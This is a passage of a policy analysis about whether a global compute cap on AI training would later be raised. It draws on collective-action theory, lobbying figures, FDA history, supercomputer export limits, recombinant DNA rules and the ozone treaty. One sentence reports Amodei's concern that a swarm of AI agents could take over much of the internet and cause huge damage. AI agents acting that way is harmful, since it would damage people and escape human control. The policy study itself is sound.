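Unlike voters, ministers can question the people who work for them. They can ask to see the safety tests behind a recommendation and have other experts check the reasoning, so they don't have to wait for a disaster to find out whether an adviser is competent. In both Fox and Van Weelden's model and Benoît and Dubra's, the official neglects prevention because the people judging him have little evidence besides the outcome. A minister who reads the safety evidence has more information, if he has the time and technical help to understand it.

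## Are the costs of an AI cap really easier to see than its benefits?

Some costs of a compute cap would be obvious from the first day, but the largest might be as hard to see as the catastrophe it prevented. A company could point to a half-built data centre it no longer needs, but nobody could identify a patient who died because the cap stopped researchers from training a model that would have found a cure. Critics of drug regulation argue that unseen losses of this kind make regulators too strict. Politicians could therefore face pressure to lower a cap as well as to raise it.

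### Who would feel the cap

The companies that build the largest data centres have the most money at stake. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the industry's total could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

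These figures overstate what a cap would put at risk, because data centres also run finished models for customers, which Scher and colleagues' plan would still allow. But if a cap made even a tenth of the investment pointless, share prices would fall within hours, and newspapers could report the loss to the nearest billion. Chip makers would suffer too, above all Nvidia, which is worth about $6 trillion. So would lenders, since Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

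Investors might not all oppose a cap. Only 16% of the fund managers Bank of America surveyed in November wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). A cap that bound every company could let each spend less without falling behind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage.

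Governments that fear a rival would count a cap as a strategic loss. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. A worldwide cap would bind China too, so the fear would then be that China was cheating, and a government can fear that without evidence.

The losses would be most visible when the cap took effect. Ten years later, companies would have stopped building data centres they could not use, and the cap would cost them only profits they had never earned. Those profits would be hypothetical, like the cap's benefits, but each company could estimate its own share and would know who stood to receive it.

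### Why a few companies can outweigh everyone else

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose that raising a cap would bring five developers $10 billion each but expose 300 million people to a risk that each would pay $200 to avoid. The public would lose $60 billion and the developers would gain $50 billion. Yet a developer could expect to profit from spending $50 million on lobbying if that improved the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. A citizen who gave $50 to oppose the increase would have almost no effect on the result, and she would get the same protection if she gave nothing.

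The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed this idea into a classification of four kinds of politics, based on whether a policy's benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many. Votes on a compute cap could fit any of the four.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's term | Example with a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Adopting a cap to protect the public at developers' expense |
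| A few | Many | Client politics | Raising it so that a few developers can train larger models |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Raising it when some developers would gain and others would lose |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Raising it to find medicines for everyone, at a risk everyone shares |

According to Wilson, a law that protects many people at the expense of a few usually needs a crisis or a skilled campaigner to pass. American drug law had both. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and doctors in Europe later linked severe birth defects to thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women had taken. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 drug amendments without the thalidomide disaster.

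Raising a cap to benefit a few developers probably wouldn't take a crisis or a famous champion. The change would be valuable to those developers, and the added risk would be spread so thinly that few voters would fight it. This is the strongest reason to expect a successful cap to be raised, and it applies even if everyone judges the danger correctly.

### What the two sides spent in 2026

The AI industry is divided over regulation, however, and two networks of political committees fought over it in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has support from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and has backing from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110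 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives both figures.

Companies also lobby the federal government directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a definition in the tax code while the other two report under the lobbying law. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though it lobbies on much besides AI.

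The midterm figures show that the side that wanted stricter AI rules spent more than its opponents. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Olson's theory allows for this, because a member of a large group may care enough, or be rich enough, to pay for what everybody wants. But a cap whose defence depended on a few wealthy donors or one AI company would be vulnerable if they changed their minds. Anthropic trains large models, and a cap would eventually stop it from training larger ones.

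Political spending is also tiny compared with the sums at stake. The two networks' combined $117 million is about what the four biggest data-centre builders invest in 75 minutes. If a vote on a cap threatened a noticeable part of that investment, companies could afford to spend many times more on politics.

Political spending by AI groups had mixed results in 2026. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. OpenAI president Greg Brockman then withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from his employees. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed were elected to Congress, but many of them held safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI networks'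 direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

An American law must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, so it is easier to block one than to pass one. While no cap exists, this gives companies that oppose regulation an advantage that doesn't depend on winning elections, but it would help the cap's defenders if Congress had written a cap into law.

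### The patients and incomes nobody can count

A cap could also do great harm that nobody would trace to it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose he is right about just one disease, which kills 100,000 people a year, and a cap delays the cure by five years. Half a million people would die of the disease during the delay, and their families would have no reason to blame the cap.

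Lost economic growth would be even harder to notice. If a cap reduced growth in average income from 2.5% to 2% a year, people would be about 9% poorer after 20 years than they would have been without it. But they would still be 49% richer than at the start, so few would feel they had lost anything.

A cap's opponents would therefore have the same trouble with evidence as its defenders. They couldn't prove that a larger model would have found the cure, or that researchers wouldn't soon find it with the models the cap allowed.

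### How fear of blame can make a drug regulator strict

A drug regulator can make two kinds of mistake. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the US Food and Drug Administration, defines them as approving a drug that is unsafe or doesn't work and failing to approve one that is safe and effective. If an approved drug kills 50 people, journalists can find their families and Congress can question the official who signed the approval. If delaying a good drug kills 5,000 people, the victims don't know the delay is to blame. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too many good drugs, even if many more people die as a result.

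An official deciding whether to raise a cap would be in a similar position to the managers who ordered too many Y2K repairs, since nobody would blame her for a cure that the cap kept from being found. On this argument, a cap can survive even though its benefits are invisible, because the main costs of keeping it are invisible too.

Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments is the classic attempt to measure the harm from such strictness. Previously, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug on safety grounds. The amendments removed the time limit and required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. The number of new drugs based on a chemical not previously sold fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

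To estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. His formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments. Britain had no such law, and American introductions of new drugs fell by more than half relative to British ones.

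He then estimated what consumers lost from the missing drugs and subtracted the money they no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

That result has several weaknesses. The formula rests on only 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, although the formula accounts for most of that fall. American Medical Association reviews also suggest that the law screened out some poor drugs. They described about 20% of drugs from 1960–62 as unproven or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with about 10% of those from 1964–70. But Peltzman calculated that avoiding such drugs saved far too little to offset the loss.

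The article also leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman discussed in a separate, longer study. Because its figure excludes the harm from dangerous drugs, it cannot show whether the law did more good than harm. Some advocates of faster approval overlook this. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the 1973 article for a finding that the amendments had not measurably improved safety, but the article expressly sets that question aside. Approval also does not guarantee safety. According to *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)*, serious adverse reactions have been found in about 10% of the drugs approved in Europe and the United States.

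Even if Peltzman's estimate is right, it doesn't show that fear of blame caused the delays, because a law that demands more tests will slow the arrival of new drugs even if regulators have no such fear. His data on hospitals are more relevant. In their first year on sale, new drugs from 1960–62 took about 14% of their market outside hospitals but less than 6% inside. After four years, the shares were about 14% and 12%. Peltzman suggests that hospitals may have held back because one bad choice would affect many patients and attract publicity, though he adds that their committees may just have been slow.

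Later research does not settle the question of motive. Ten of the 15 studies in the review of FDA decisions mainly measured how quickly the agency decided, and what affects speed may not affect whether a drug is approved. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The harm from delay was visible in that case because governments were publishing the number of deaths every day.

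Estimates alone seem to have had little effect on policy. A 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that officials and other specialists gave to studies of overly strict drug approval. Economists had estimated the cost of the missing drugs but could not identify the particular patients who had been harmed by going without them.

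### Comparisons that a worldwide cap would remove

The thalidomide case shows that an official can get credit for an averted disaster. President John F. Kennedy gave an award for distinguished service to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up the drug's approval. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the agency had not rejected thalidomide, and argues that it would probably have approved the drug eventually. Americans could still see what they had escaped, because affected children were being born in Europe.

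Comparisons with other countries also showed the harm done by strict drug regulation. In the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag" because patients in Britain and elsewhere could get new medicines years before Americans could. So an American doctor could name a drug that worked and a patient who was not allowed to have it.

A worldwide cap would remove both comparisons. If only some countries had a cap, their citizens could watch what happened in countries without one. They would probably see the benefits of larger models before the dangers, because companies advertise useful products immediately, while a rare catastrophe might take years to occur.

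### Who would take the blame after a raise

An AI catastrophe could be fairly easy to trace to a decision to raise the cap. Investigators would compare the compute used to train the model with the old limit to see whether that limit would have forbidden the model. Officials who had approved the raise would find it hard to deny responsibility.

Fear of blame would nevertheless be weaker in some ways than at a drug regulator. A reviewer signs off on one drug, whereas dozens of governments might vote together to raise a cap, and each could blame the others. The catastrophe might come long after the ministers involved had left office, or leave no survivors to blame them. Officials guarding a successful cap would also lack the long list of past victims that drug reviewers remember.

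Smaller disasters would leave plenty of people to do so. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A politician could easily imagine the hearings that would follow if such an attack came from a model she had voted to legalise.

She would have to weigh that against the new investment and jobs that raising the cap could bring before the next election. A drug reviewer on a fixed salary gains much less from an approval, so the comparison with the FDA probably overstates how cautious elected politicians would be.

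### What voters think they would lose

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 80% considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but that 54% of Republicans also thought the pace was too fast.

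Other polls found similar results, although their questions differed. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 1% too slowly. Voters also preferred caution when a pollster mentioned a drawback. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on its development until developers had proved it safe.

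Many of these voters don't seem to find the costs of restraint obvious. The costs that companies see clearly fall mostly on the companies themselves. In Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), David Byler, a pollster at Noble Predictive Insights, said that someone with an ordinary job will feel that "you don't lose anything by regulating AI".

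A cap might also have benefits that people could see without imagining a catastrophe. Many voters dislike data centres or fear for their jobs, and 43 American cities voted in 2026 to restrict data-centre construction. If a cap slowed that construction or the automation of work, its supporters could cite those benefits even in a year without AI incidents. The effect might be small, since companies would still need data centres to run permitted models.

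However, broad support doesn't guarantee a policy. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The survey was conducted for a think tank that favours caution. More than three years later, the United States still has no cap. As Olson would have expected, most people can hold an opinion for years without voting on it.

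It is less clear how much AI matters to voters than what they think of it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported a midterm exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But shortly before the election, HR NEWS (2026) wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. People are more likely to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name.

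These polls were also taken in a world without a cap, where AI is changing quickly and its failures make the news. After ten years under a cap, fewer people might feel that AI was moving too fast, because the cap had slowed it down.

### When a cap would be raised and when it would stick

Developers would be most likely to get a higher cap if few people were watching. When little-known officials decide whether to change a technical number, developers have the advantage that Olson described. Their chances would also improve if the cap's wealthy defenders lost interest or wanted to train larger models themselves.

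A cap would be more likely to stay too strict if a named official had to approve every raise and explain the decision in public. Occasional accidents with permitted models would have a similar effect, because officials would continue to fear blame. The public's current distrust of AI companies would also discourage raises, since voters would see them as favours to the industry.

Identifiable victims of the cap could change that quickly. People with a fatal illness already know who they are, and they have much less to fear from a risky decision than healthy people do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He tells the story in an essay that argues for slowing down, so someone can feel the loss keenly and still accept a delay. But suppose a large model trained before the cap helped cure one cancer. Patients with a similar cancer could then argue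 that a larger model might save them, and AI companies would have a strong reason to fund their campaign.

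## Have other limits been loosened after they seemed to work?

Governments have often loosened limits, but in the best-documented cases this was not because the limits' success had made the danger look exaggerated. The closest precedent for a compute cap is an American limit on exporting powerful computers, which presidents raised nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. They raised it mainly because computers were getting faster and manufacturers wanted to sell more of them. Biologists relaxed the 1976 American rules on genetic engineering after deciding the danger was smaller than they had feared. By contrast, governments repeatedly tightened the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

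### A limit on computing power that rose a thousandfold

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom. In a briefing for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) say that CoCom's effect became clear only after the bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how backward its technology was. A planned economy might have fallen behind even without the controls. Despite this apparent success, CoCom broke up in 1994 because its members couldn't agree on which countries to control.

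American law continued to restrict exports of fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. Exporters needed a licence for any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This rule applied to a machine's speed, whereas a training cap would limit the total number of operations in a training run. It was also not a ban, since officials could approve sales of faster machines.

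From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. Exporters needed no licence to sell to Western Europe or Japan, and could sell almost nothing to Iran or North Korea. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in a middle group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. For 1992 and 1994, it shows the earlier general limit.

| Change announced | No licence needed up to | Multiple of the 1992 limit | Main reason given |
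|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | 1 | Starting point |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 | New computers and new uses for them |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 | Slower computers had become too common to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 | Rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 | No meaningful standard for control |
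| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 | Servers of this speed would soon be on sale worldwide |

The increases became larger and more frequent. In the 30 months from July 1999, the export limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. If governments raised a training cap of 10^24 FLOP by the same factor as presidents raised the export limit over the whole decade, the cap would end up just below 10^27 FLOP. It would have passed through almost the entire range of ceilings that treaty drafters have proposed.

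### What computer makers claimed and what auditors found

The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study offered no empirical evidence for these conclusions. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the researchers had also been asked to assess what countries such as China could do with faster computers, but they lacked the data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either, because it had not been told to make one.

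The number of export licences issued fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, and some got it wrong or broke the law. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute and had to be returned. In June 1998, two and a half years after the increase, the Energy Department finished a study of how such computers could help foreign nuclear programmes. It concluded that China's programme would benefit most.

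Congress had already tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the middle group, and officials had ten days to object. The president could still raise the limit but had to explain each increase to Congress. His report had to cover three things:

- whether buyers could get equally fast computers from other countries
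- every military use of computers between the old limit and the new one
- how those uses would affect American national security

Presidents sent the reports and raised the limit, but GAO kept finding the reports inadequate. It criticised both reports from 2000 in *Export Controls* (2000), the next one in *Export Controls* (2001) and the one behind the 2002 increase in *Export Controls* (2002). It reached the same conclusion in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). These findings didn't stop any increase, because the law required the president to give reasons but didn't make an increase depend on their quality.

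The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take over the Chinese market if the limit stayed where it was. The president's report named ten companies that would make these servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing them by May 2002. Several others had no plans to, because there was too little software or demand.

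Commerce officials had not formally studied what foreign companies were selling. They told GAO that industry had already made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. The president's report also claimed that fast computers would be of little or no value to countries that didn't know how to use them. It didn't discuss China or Russia, although earlier reports to Congress had acknowledged that both had that expertise.

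The trade at stake was small at the time. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. Japan, the other main exporter, sold none to China, Russia or India. But the companies cared about future sales, and had told Defense officials that China was the long-term market that mattered. Olson's theory predicts this imbalance.

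### The limit really was out of date

But some increase was unavoidable. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the 1996 limit had still applied, companies would have needed a licence to send many office computers to China.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower computers in a cluster. In 2000, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO found that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". The State Department used this argument to defend the 2002 increase.

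But a cluster was not a perfect substitute. Its owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically, and in October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that clusters didn't match the capabilities of a single fast machine. A higher limit therefore gave foreign weapons designers something they would have struggled to build themselves. GAO thought the 2002 increase premature, but mainly criticized the analysis behind it. It didn't show that the increase had harmed anyone, and it couldn't have, because American officials were unable to check what many of the exported computers were being used for. More than 700 inspections in China were overdue.

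Industry and government experts had also concluded that MTOPS no longer described how well a computer performed. In 2006, the Commerce Department replaced it with a formula that counted only high-precision calculations. The department explained in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that this would concentrate controls on the specialised machines that mattered most to national security. A new measure can be an improvement, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much looser the limit has become. Ten years later, the United States raised the limit under the new formula too, following an international agreement, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

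A training cap wouldn't become obsolete in quite the same way. The export limit covered more and more ordinary computers as they became faster, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP involves the same number of operations on any computer. Cheaper chips would still let more companies reach the cap, and each of them would then have a reason to want it raised.

The United States also raised its limit without waiting for its partners. In 1993 it decided to raise the level in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and raised its own level only to 1,500. After the 2002 increase, the American limit was 190,000 MTOPS, while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country group that had replaced CoCom, remained at 28,000. American companies could sell a wider range of computers without a licence than their foreign competitors. State Department officials feared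 that this would make other agreements harder to reach. A country that raised its own limit under a compute cap would give its developers a similar advantage, and the other members would have good reason to follow.

The United States later tightened its controls on computing power again. In 2022, the Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to China, as Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. A year later it closed loopholes and required companies to give notice before exporting some chips just below the limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The country had raised its limits for decades, but once officials saw a new military danger in computing power, they were willing to impose costs on one of its most valuable industries.

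### How biologists relaxed their own rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Some of them worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that caused an epidemic. They postponed certain experiments, and about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research in the United States, issued guidelines that called for stricter laboratory precautions in experiments thought to be more dangerous.

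The committee that wrote the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, like the drafters of a compute cap, had to guess how dangerous the work was. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, later joked that it had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he writes that the rules clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who thought it very unlikely that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic.

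Changing the rules still took until January 1979. The guidelines had no procedure for revising them, and NIH had to deal with public hearings, an environmental impact statement, two lawsuits and a dozen bills in Congress. Under the procedure added in the new version, anyone could propose a change, but NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before an expert committee discussed it in public, and the director made the final decision. The government also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

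After that, the rules loosened quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main steps:

- In January 1980, NIH relaxed the precautions for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used.
- In November 1980, it relaxed physical precautions further and simplified the notices that researchers had to file.
- In July 1981, it exempted research with K-12 and a few similar organisms from the guidelines.
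- In April 1982, it adopted a broader revision that the committee had approved by 17 votes to 3. The rules remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Scientists had been testing the danger in the meantime. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injecting mice with the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at infecting them than injecting the complete virus. Mice that ate the DNA didn't become infected at all. The results made an accidental epidemic look less likely, but they didn't show that viral DNA was harmless, because the injected DNA could still infect mice. In March 1978, a federal court had refused a plaintiff's request to block a risk study by two of Israel's co-authors, Rowe and Martin.

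Such experiments were better evidence than the lack of epidemics, since many laboratories were working under strict precautions, which could also explain why there were none. Johnson writes that after ten years of experience many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Some of them may have given too much weight to the years without an epidemic, but others had good evidence from infection experts and from the experiments.

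The people who relaxed the rules also had an interest in doing so. Biologists wanted to get on with their work, and many resented having to ask NIH to approve every change to a project. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had objected from the start that NIH would be regulating research it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore was among those who had publicly asked NIH to write guidelines, but in 1981 he and a colleague proposed making them voluntary and abolishing the penalties.

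Baltimore may have changed his mind because he learned that the danger was small, or because he tired of restrictions on his own field. NIH rejected the voluntary code, which suggests that the committee wasn't simply doing what researchers wanted. No epidemic is known to have come from the exempted experiments, so relaxing the rules seems to have been correct.

Fredrickson thought people might one day regard the whole affair as "a social aberration". He still defended the original caution, because uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to be careful until more is known. On that view, loosening the rules did not mean that adopting them had been foolish.

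This is the best precedent for a justified increase in a compute cap. But biologists could study the suspected danger in a few mice inside a laboratory, whereas a cap would forbid AI researchers from running the equivalent test.

### Ozone and whales

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Tabarrok's example of a warning mistaken for a false alarm involves this treaty, which is often called the world's most successful international agreement, according to Marginal Revolution. If success alone caused limits to loosen, it should have been an obvious candidate.

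Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol instead of loosening it. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Scientists had linked CFCs to the growing hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which strengthened the case for tighter limits, and manufacturers had a commercial interest in tighter limits because they had developed substitutes to sell.

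The treaty also has a procedure for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers. At least every four years, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. Governments then try to agree on an "adjustment" by consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

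The procedure was useful for tightening limits because it was fast, but the same speed could be risky in a compute treaty if members wanted to loosen the cap. Another difference is that scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, so if the limits had been too weak, they would have seen the damage continue and governments could have acted. Scientists have no equivalent measurement for a danger that begins only when somebody trains a sufficiently large model.

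The ban on commercial whaling shows that countries can opt out of a limit they can't change. The International Whaling Commission agreed to the ban in 1982, and it took effect a few years later. Whaling countries have never won the three-quarters majority needed to change it. Norway used its right to object and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan argued that some populations were large enough to hunt, and in 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Because researchers can count whales, Japan's argument didn't depend on anyone misunderstanding why the danger had faded. The ban is still in place, but it no longer covers some of the countries that most wanted to hunt.

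A strict voting rule could protect a compute cap in the same way and cause the same problem. The problem could be worse for compute, because a few whaling ships can't undo the recovery of every whale population, but a single country outside the cap might train a model that all the others had agreed not to train.

### AI rules that governments and companies have already relaxed

AI rules have loosened three times since the start of 2025. Caputo notes that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set the American reporting threshold, on his first day back in office. His administration saw such rules as obstacles to American leadership in AI. Many measures begun under the order stayed in place until individual agencies could withdraw them.

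In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing dangerous models. The company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. But the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

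None of these rules was a compute cap, and none had prevented a catastrophe as far as anyone knows. The executive order was less than 15 months old, and the European duties had not begun to apply. Anthropic gave up a promise that might have become a heavy burden later. The rules had hardly had time to produce results that anyone could mistake for proof that AI was harmless.

These cases do show that AI rules can weaken before they are tested. A president could revoke the American order, and Anthropic could change its own promise. Relaxing the European rules required a new law. A compute cap in a treaty would be harder to abandon than the order or the promise, but fear of losing a race could put just as much pressure on it.

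### Four causes of a looser limit

The reasons for changing these limits fall into four groups, and most cases involve more than one.

A limit can change because new evidence shows that the danger is smaller than people feared, as with genetic engineering, or greater, as with ozone. It can also become obsolete when technology changes what it covers. Organised interests can press for changes that benefit them whether or not the danger has changed. The remaining cause is the prevention paradox, in which the limit's success makes the danger look exaggerated.

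| Limit | Who wanted the change | Reason given | What followed | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports, 1994–2002 | Computer makers and presidents | Faster computers were widely available or soon would be | The limit rose to 974 times its 1992 level; the military effect is unknown | Obsolescence, organised interests |
| Genetic engineering, 1979–1982 | Biologists | The risk was lower than first thought | No known epidemic | New evidence, organised interests, perhaps the prevention paradox |
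| Ozone treaty, 1990–1992 | Governments and scientists | Ozone loss was more serious than expected | An earlier end to CFC use | New evidence, with manufacturers' support |
| Whaling ban, since the 1980s | Norway and Japan | Some populations could support hunting | The ban stayed, but whaling resumed outside it | Organised interests, new evidence |
| US AI order, 2025 | President Trump | Barriers to American leadership in AI | The reporting order lapsed | Change of government, fear of rivals |
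| Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | Anthropic | Competition | The company may continue where it had promised to pause | Organised interests, fear of rivals |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | European Commission and companies | Technical standards were not ready | Delays until December 2027 and August 2028 | Unready standards, organised interests |

The genetic engineering rules are the only case here in which the prevention paradox may have contributed to a looser limit, and better evidence probably explains that decision on its own. Thailand and Swaziland, which cut malaria control after it succeeded, remain clearer examples. The computer export limit is more worrying for supporters of a compute cap, because it rose so far and the paradox isn't needed to explain why. Officials accepted an industry forecast that was mostly wrong and didn't investigate the military consequences that the law required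 them to consider.

The four causes can also be hard to tell apart. A company that wants a higher limit for commercial reasons will rarely say so, and will probably argue that the limit is obsolete or the danger exaggerated. That argument may still be true, as it was when desktop computers overtook the 1996 export limit, so officials have to check the claim itself, whoever makes it. This would have been fairly easy in 2002, when GAO settled the question of the 32-processor servers largely by asking ten companies. A claim that larger AI models are safe would be much harder to check.

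These cases also can't show how often successful limits are loosened, because they aren't a random sample. Most are well known because people fought over them. The records are also uneven. Whenever a president raised the computer limit, Congress required a report and a GAO review of it. Those increases left hundreds of pages of evidence, but nobody had to write a report in years when a limit stayed the same.

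## Why does an unchanged cap become looser every year?

An unchanged compute cap becomes looser because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. By contrast, the American limit on computer exports became stricter whenever presidents left it unchanged. If governments left a compute cap at 10^24 FLOP for ten years, the cap would probably allow far more capable models at the end than at the beginning, even though nobody had approved the change.

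### How the same compute produces a better model

Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. Some of it comes from better designs, such as the transformer, which most of today's language models use. The name is slightly misleading because better training data also contributes.

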